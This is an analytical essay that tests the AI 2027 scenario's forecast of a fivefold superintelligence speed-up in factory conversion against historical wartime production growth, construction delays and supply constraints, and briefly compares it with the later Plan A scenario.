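The closest thing to evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues offer is a statement by Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. They reason that superintelligences would be as far above Musk as he is above ordinary construction managers, and would think faster as well. But they distrust Huang's statement, and say they would otherwise have forecast much faster growth. They are right to discount it, because Musk's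 Memphis project saved some of that time by starting with an existing factory.

The same number came up in an online discussion about converting car factories to make robots. One participant argued that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, seemed to work about five times as fast as Blue Origin, and that superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Musk's companies as they were of their competitors. Another found a fivefold speed-up plausible. This argument is better than Huang's remark because it concerns hardware and covers many years, but it compares an unusually fast company with an unusually slow one. The American arms industry of 1942 had firm orders and a government that could halt civilian production, so it had less slack for a better manager to remove than Blue Origin did.

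The discussion also generously assumed that wartime output of a product like combat aircraft could rise tenfold in a year. American munitions output rose 13-fold between 1940 and 1942, so a tenfold rise took about 21 months. Because growth compounds, multiplying an exaggerated wartime pace by five would exaggerate the resulting output enormously.

The dates in the scenario are uncertain too. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. That range applies to AI research and is separate from the fivefold speed-up of factories.

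### A 60-fold rise

Denain and Rivière assume that the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million a year takes a 60-fold rise, or 5.9 doublings. If the conversion starts at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending, output has to double every two months, or every month if it starts in the middle of 2028.

Halving the starting output adds one doubling to the growth required. If American factories were making 50,000 of the 200,000 robots a year and had to reach a million a month without China, their output would have to rise 240-fold, or 7.9 doublings.

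Suppose output once grew by an annual multiplier g, and superintelligence now makes the same process run s times as fast for T years. Then:

rise in output = g^(sT)

The next table applies this to four earlier cases.

| Historical pace | Annual multiplier | Years for a 60-fold rise | Rise in 6 months at five times the pace | Rise in 12 months at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American munitions, 1942 | 4.44 | 2.7 | 42-fold | 1,700-fold |
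| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 | 4.0 | 13-fold | 170-fold |
| Soviet munitions, 1942 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| American 155 mm shells, 2022–26 | 1.26 | 18 | 1.8-fold | 3-fold |

If the programme starts in mid-2028, it would need a speed-up of 5.5 at the American pace of 1942 and 8 at the pace of fighter aircraft, so a fivefold speed-up falls short in both cases, though only slightly in the first. If it starts at the end of 2027, speed-ups of 2.7 and 4 are enough. Starting six months earlier therefore roughly halves the speed-up needed.

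The last column also shows where the formula stops being reliable. A 1,700-fold rise would mean 340 million humanoids a year, but that figure depends on the growth of 1942 continuing for five years, when it actually lasted for one.

A fairer test replays the whole American mobilization at five times its real speed, including the slowdown at the end. Six months of the scenario then correspond to the 30 months from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940 to November 1942, when munitions output was about 18 times its starting level. Twelve months cover the entire war, over which output rose about 28-fold. Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, the replay gives 3.6 million a year after six months and 5.6 million after twelve, both well short of 12 million.

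Tank production may be a better comparison than munitions as a whole. Humanoid production is tiny, as tank production was in 1940, whereas the United States was already making a fair quantity of munitions that year. American factories made 95 times as many tanks in 1943 as in 1940, and an increase of that size would take a little over seven months at five times the speed. On this comparison, the scenario is possible if the buildup starts at the end of 2027, but slightly too fast if it starts in the middle of 2028.

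Tank makers could use the steel, engines and machine shops of a large vehicle industry. Humanoid robot makers may lack that advantage, because the suppliers of their precision gears would have to expand almost as fast as the robot factories.

### What counts as a robot

The world already makes about 4 million robots a month if robot vacuum cleaners and drones count. AI 2027 clearly means more capable machines, but the million a month in its slowdown ending includes autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Many of the new robots can't move around and would be better described as machine tools.

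If we count humanoids, four-legged robots and robotic arms, the trends that Denain and Rivière give put output at about 1.4 million a year at the end of 2027. To reach a million a month, or 12 million a year, output would have to grow about 8.6-fold. That would take 17 months at the American pace of 1942, without any help from superintelligence, and three and a half months at five times that pace. At the faster pace, AI 2027's claim looks quite reasonable, even if the buildup starts in mid-2028.

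A million robots a month is even easier to reach if autonomous vehicles count as robots. If superintelligence wrote software good enough to drive an ordinary car with a few added cameras and a computer, American car factories could make nearly a million robots a month without changing much else. That total would be a poor measure of how many machines could assemble a motor or pour concrete.

Weighting robots by fixed prices, as a munitions index does for weapons, would prevent a jump in the number of vacuum cleaners from hiding a failure to make humanoids. A humanoid at $30,000 would count a hundred times as much as a vacuum cleaner at $300. A forecast of a million robots a month is hard to prove wrong if it doesn't list types or prices.

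### Robots building robots cannot explain the first year

The growth rates in *AI 2027* are too low for robots building more robots to explain the rise. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a self-sufficient economy of robots and factories would double in about a year, similar to Forethought's estimate. They expect trade with the ordinary economy to shorten the doubling time. They also describe economic growth speeding up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold. If the present economy doubles every 20 years, that means doubling every seven or eight months. An industry growing at that rate would triple in a year, far short of the 60-fold rise.

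Nearly all of the first year's increase would therefore have to come from factories, machines and parts that people had already made for other purposes. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this, and expect trade with the human economy to matter most at the beginning, when there is plenty of existing equipment to take over.

AI 2027 supports the one-year doubling time with a calculation about a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. AI 2027 estimates the plant's own weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has a little over 60 per cent as much floor space. By that comparison, the plant weighs at most about 600,000 tons, so it makes its own weight in cars in under five months.

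Like Forethought's first estimate, the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations behind the factory. It also leaves out the suppliers of the factory's steel, glass and parts, and it treats a ton of car as equal to a ton of factory, although a press that stamps car doors is much harder to replace than the same weight of doors. The result shows that a year is not absurdly short, but it is weak evidence that a year is enough.

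Construction delays are a further limit, and they matter more when growth is fast. Binder sets out the reason in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, using an imaginary economy with one industry that reinvests all its output. Let r be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year, and L the delay in years before the new capital starts work. The growth rate g then satisfies:

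g = r × e^(−gL)

When output is growing quickly, the capital that comes into use today was made from the output of L years ago, when the economy was much smaller. A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from about 17 months to 20 if r is 0.5, and from about 4 months to 7 if r is 2.

By the same formula, a 60-fold rise in a year through self-reproduction would require each dollar of plant to produce about $32 of new plant a year with a six-month delay, or almost $6 with a one-month delay. American manufacturing adds value worth only about half of its capital each year.

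Binder assumes that AGI would eliminate the time spent on regulation but could shorten physical work only to the fastest times people have already achieved. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence would beat those times.

### Which stages could superintelligence shorten?

When a whole project goes five times as fast, its stages can still speed up by different amounts. Superintelligence could probably speed up paperwork far more than fivefold and metal cutting far less. The next table divides a 36-month wartime project into four stages that run one after another. Willow Run took about 36 months to go from ground-breaking to its promised rate, but the stage lengths and speed-ups in the table are invented.

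| Stage | Months at wartime pace | Assumed speed-up | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and approvals | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Design of the product and its tools | 6 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Making tools, building and installing plant | 14 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Raising output to the full rate | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Whole project | 36 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The result depends mostly on the third stage. If superintelligence only doubled the speed of that stage, the whole project would go 3.8 times as fast. If that stage took as long as before, the project would go 2.2 times as fast, and only 2.6 times as fast even if all the other stages were instantaneous. A fivefold speed-up is possible only if the work that can't be sped up takes less than a fifth of the original time.

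In 1940, aircraft makers held out for months over profits and taxes before signing contracts. AI 2027 removes most of this delay, because special economic zones waive the rules on approvals and OpenBrain can buy factories with a small fraction of its shares. Factory owners also expect huge profits and compete to take part. This is plausible for owners who believe in the new robots. Others might hold out for more money, since OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and in a hurry, which puts it in a poor position to bargain.

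**Design.** Superintelligence could very quickly draw a robot and all its tooling, and simulate how the robot would move. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say it would still need some real experiments, though far fewer than human engineers do. Some of these take a minimum time because they test wear. Testing whether a gear survives 2,000 hours of work takes 83 days, even running day and night. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads, but then they have to trust that the gear fails the same way it would in normal use.

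A new design may also slow the conversion, even if it is much better. In the race ending, the AI's designs are generations ahead of existing ones. New designs delayed both Willow Run and the Mesquite shell plant. A government that wanted robots by the end of the year might do better to choose a mediocre robot that existing machines could make.

**Tools and plant.** Recent factory construction has been faster than wartime construction, but less than three times as fast. Willow Run took at most 14 months from ground-breaking to its first bomber, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took 8 months to reach trial production. Converting an existing plant is not necessarily quicker. According to Denain and Rivière, Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol cars to electric ones. Switching from cars to robots would be a bigger change.

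Much of that time is spent waiting. A machine sits in a crate until an electrician is free, or a crew stops because a part is late. A superintelligence that tracked every delivery and worker could remove a lot of this waiting, and working through the night could save more time. Faster planning would not shorten some other steps, such as shipping heavy machines across an ocean or waiting for concrete to harden.

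New machine tools are the most difficult case. Making the tools that cut gears requires existing machine tools, which are probably already in use, as they were in 1942. Superintelligence could decide which orders mattered most and take tools from less urgent work, as the War Production Board tried to do, but it would still need the new tools before it could cut the gears.

The argument that superintelligence could speed up production is strongest at the stage of raising output, where much of the wartime delay occurred, partly because managers were scarce. In the scenario, AI watches every worker through a camera and explains how to install each piece of equipment. New workers would need little training before they started, and workers at one plant could learn immediately from a mistake at another.

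Finding faults would still take time, because fixes have to be physically tested. If a new joint cracks, the factory has to change the part, make another batch and test it. Superintelligence might guess the cause on the first attempt where human engineers would need five, which alone could make this stage several times as fast.

The table describes a single factory, and a national programme would have more trouble getting inputs. Twelve million humanoids a year would need 24 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. Reducer makers would have to go through the same four stages, and some would have to wait for new tools before starting the third. A humanoid factory that was ready in seven months could stand idle for several more while it waited for reducers.

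Chips are another possible limit. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* had thought that the difficulty of doubling output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to rapid industrial growth, but considered it unlikely to prevent a fairly fast expansion. Within a year, the stock of chips and chip factories is nearly fixed. Robots that rely on a large AI in a data centre, as those in the scenario do when online, also use some of the data centre's chips.

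### Could five be too low?

Kokotajlo and colleagues think that superintelligence could eventually achieve a doubling time far shorter than one year and, like Forethought, point to how fast insects multiply. They imagine an economy resembling a new kind of algae, which doubles twice a day until it covers the oceans. One contributor to the online discussion described a fivefold improvement on wartime mobilization as the lower bound and molecular machines as the upper extreme.

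These possibilities concern technology that doesn't exist yet. In 2028 a superintelligence would start with car factories and would have to build the first advanced machines with ordinary ones. A more relevant reason to go above five is that the Americans wasted a lot of time and steel during the war on surplus factories and mismatched parts. A planner that avoided this waste would gain speed without any new technology.

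The scenario also includes a reserve of labour like the American unemployed of 1940, because AI has put many office workers out of a job by 2028. Without those job losses, the zones would have had to draw far more of their workers from existing factories, including their own suppliers.

### Could it be too high?

People with experience of industry tend to object that factories contain a huge number of small problems that take specialists and repeated trials to solve. Even a task that sounds as simple as bending sheet metal accurately is notoriously hard to automate. These objections are strongest against robots working alone and weaker against the first year of the scenario, when human workers do most of the handling and AI mainly gives instructions.

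The Asterisk debate between Cotra and Lee includes evidence from products that already work. One robot company had adequate hardware and needed no breakthrough, but six years later its machines were still not everywhere, apparently because of reliability, repairs and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis already work, but the company will still need years to replace most human drivers.

Both companies expanded in peacetime and had to earn their money from customers. A government that wanted robots for an arms race would accept thin profits, so these cases probably understate how fast a mobilized country could expand production. Repairs are a more lasting problem. If factories made a million robots a month and each robot needed a skilled mechanic for one day a month, the 12 million robots made in a year would need 12 million days of repair work a month. At 20 working days a month, that would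 take 600,000 mechanics, unless robots could do the repairs.

The fivefold figure also doesn't account for competition between rivals. In the race ending, both countries expand at once and would bid for many of the same gears, chips and machine tools. In a real arms race, each would also have good reason to cut off the other's supplies. Most of the recent growth in reducer output comes from China, so an American programme could quickly lose access to reducers, its scarcest part.

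### Whether Plan A changed the pace

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a footnote to the scenario, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average doubling time of 16 months, slower than the seven or eight months implied by the earlier scenario.

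The pace is slower in Plan A because governments deliberately limit robot production, not because of a new estimate of what factories can do. Governments also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones so that all sides can monitor it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, whereas the zones in *AI 2027* exist to free factories from rules. According to the footnote, the world would have grown even faster without the limits, so the group does not seem to have become pessimistic about industry.

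Superintelligence without an agreement now arrives in 2030 instead of at the end of 2027, and this change matters more for the target of a million robots a month. The later start makes the target much easier to reach, because ordinary companies would have spent the extra years building robot factories. If humanoid output kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would be 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Output would then have to grow less than fourfold to reach 12 million a year, which would take 11 months at the rate American munitions production grew in 1942. If output doubled only every 18 months, it would be 800,000 a year by the end of 2030, and reaching the target at the 1942 rate would take 22 months. Superintelligence would then have to make the conversion only about twice as fast as the wartime one to finish it within a year.
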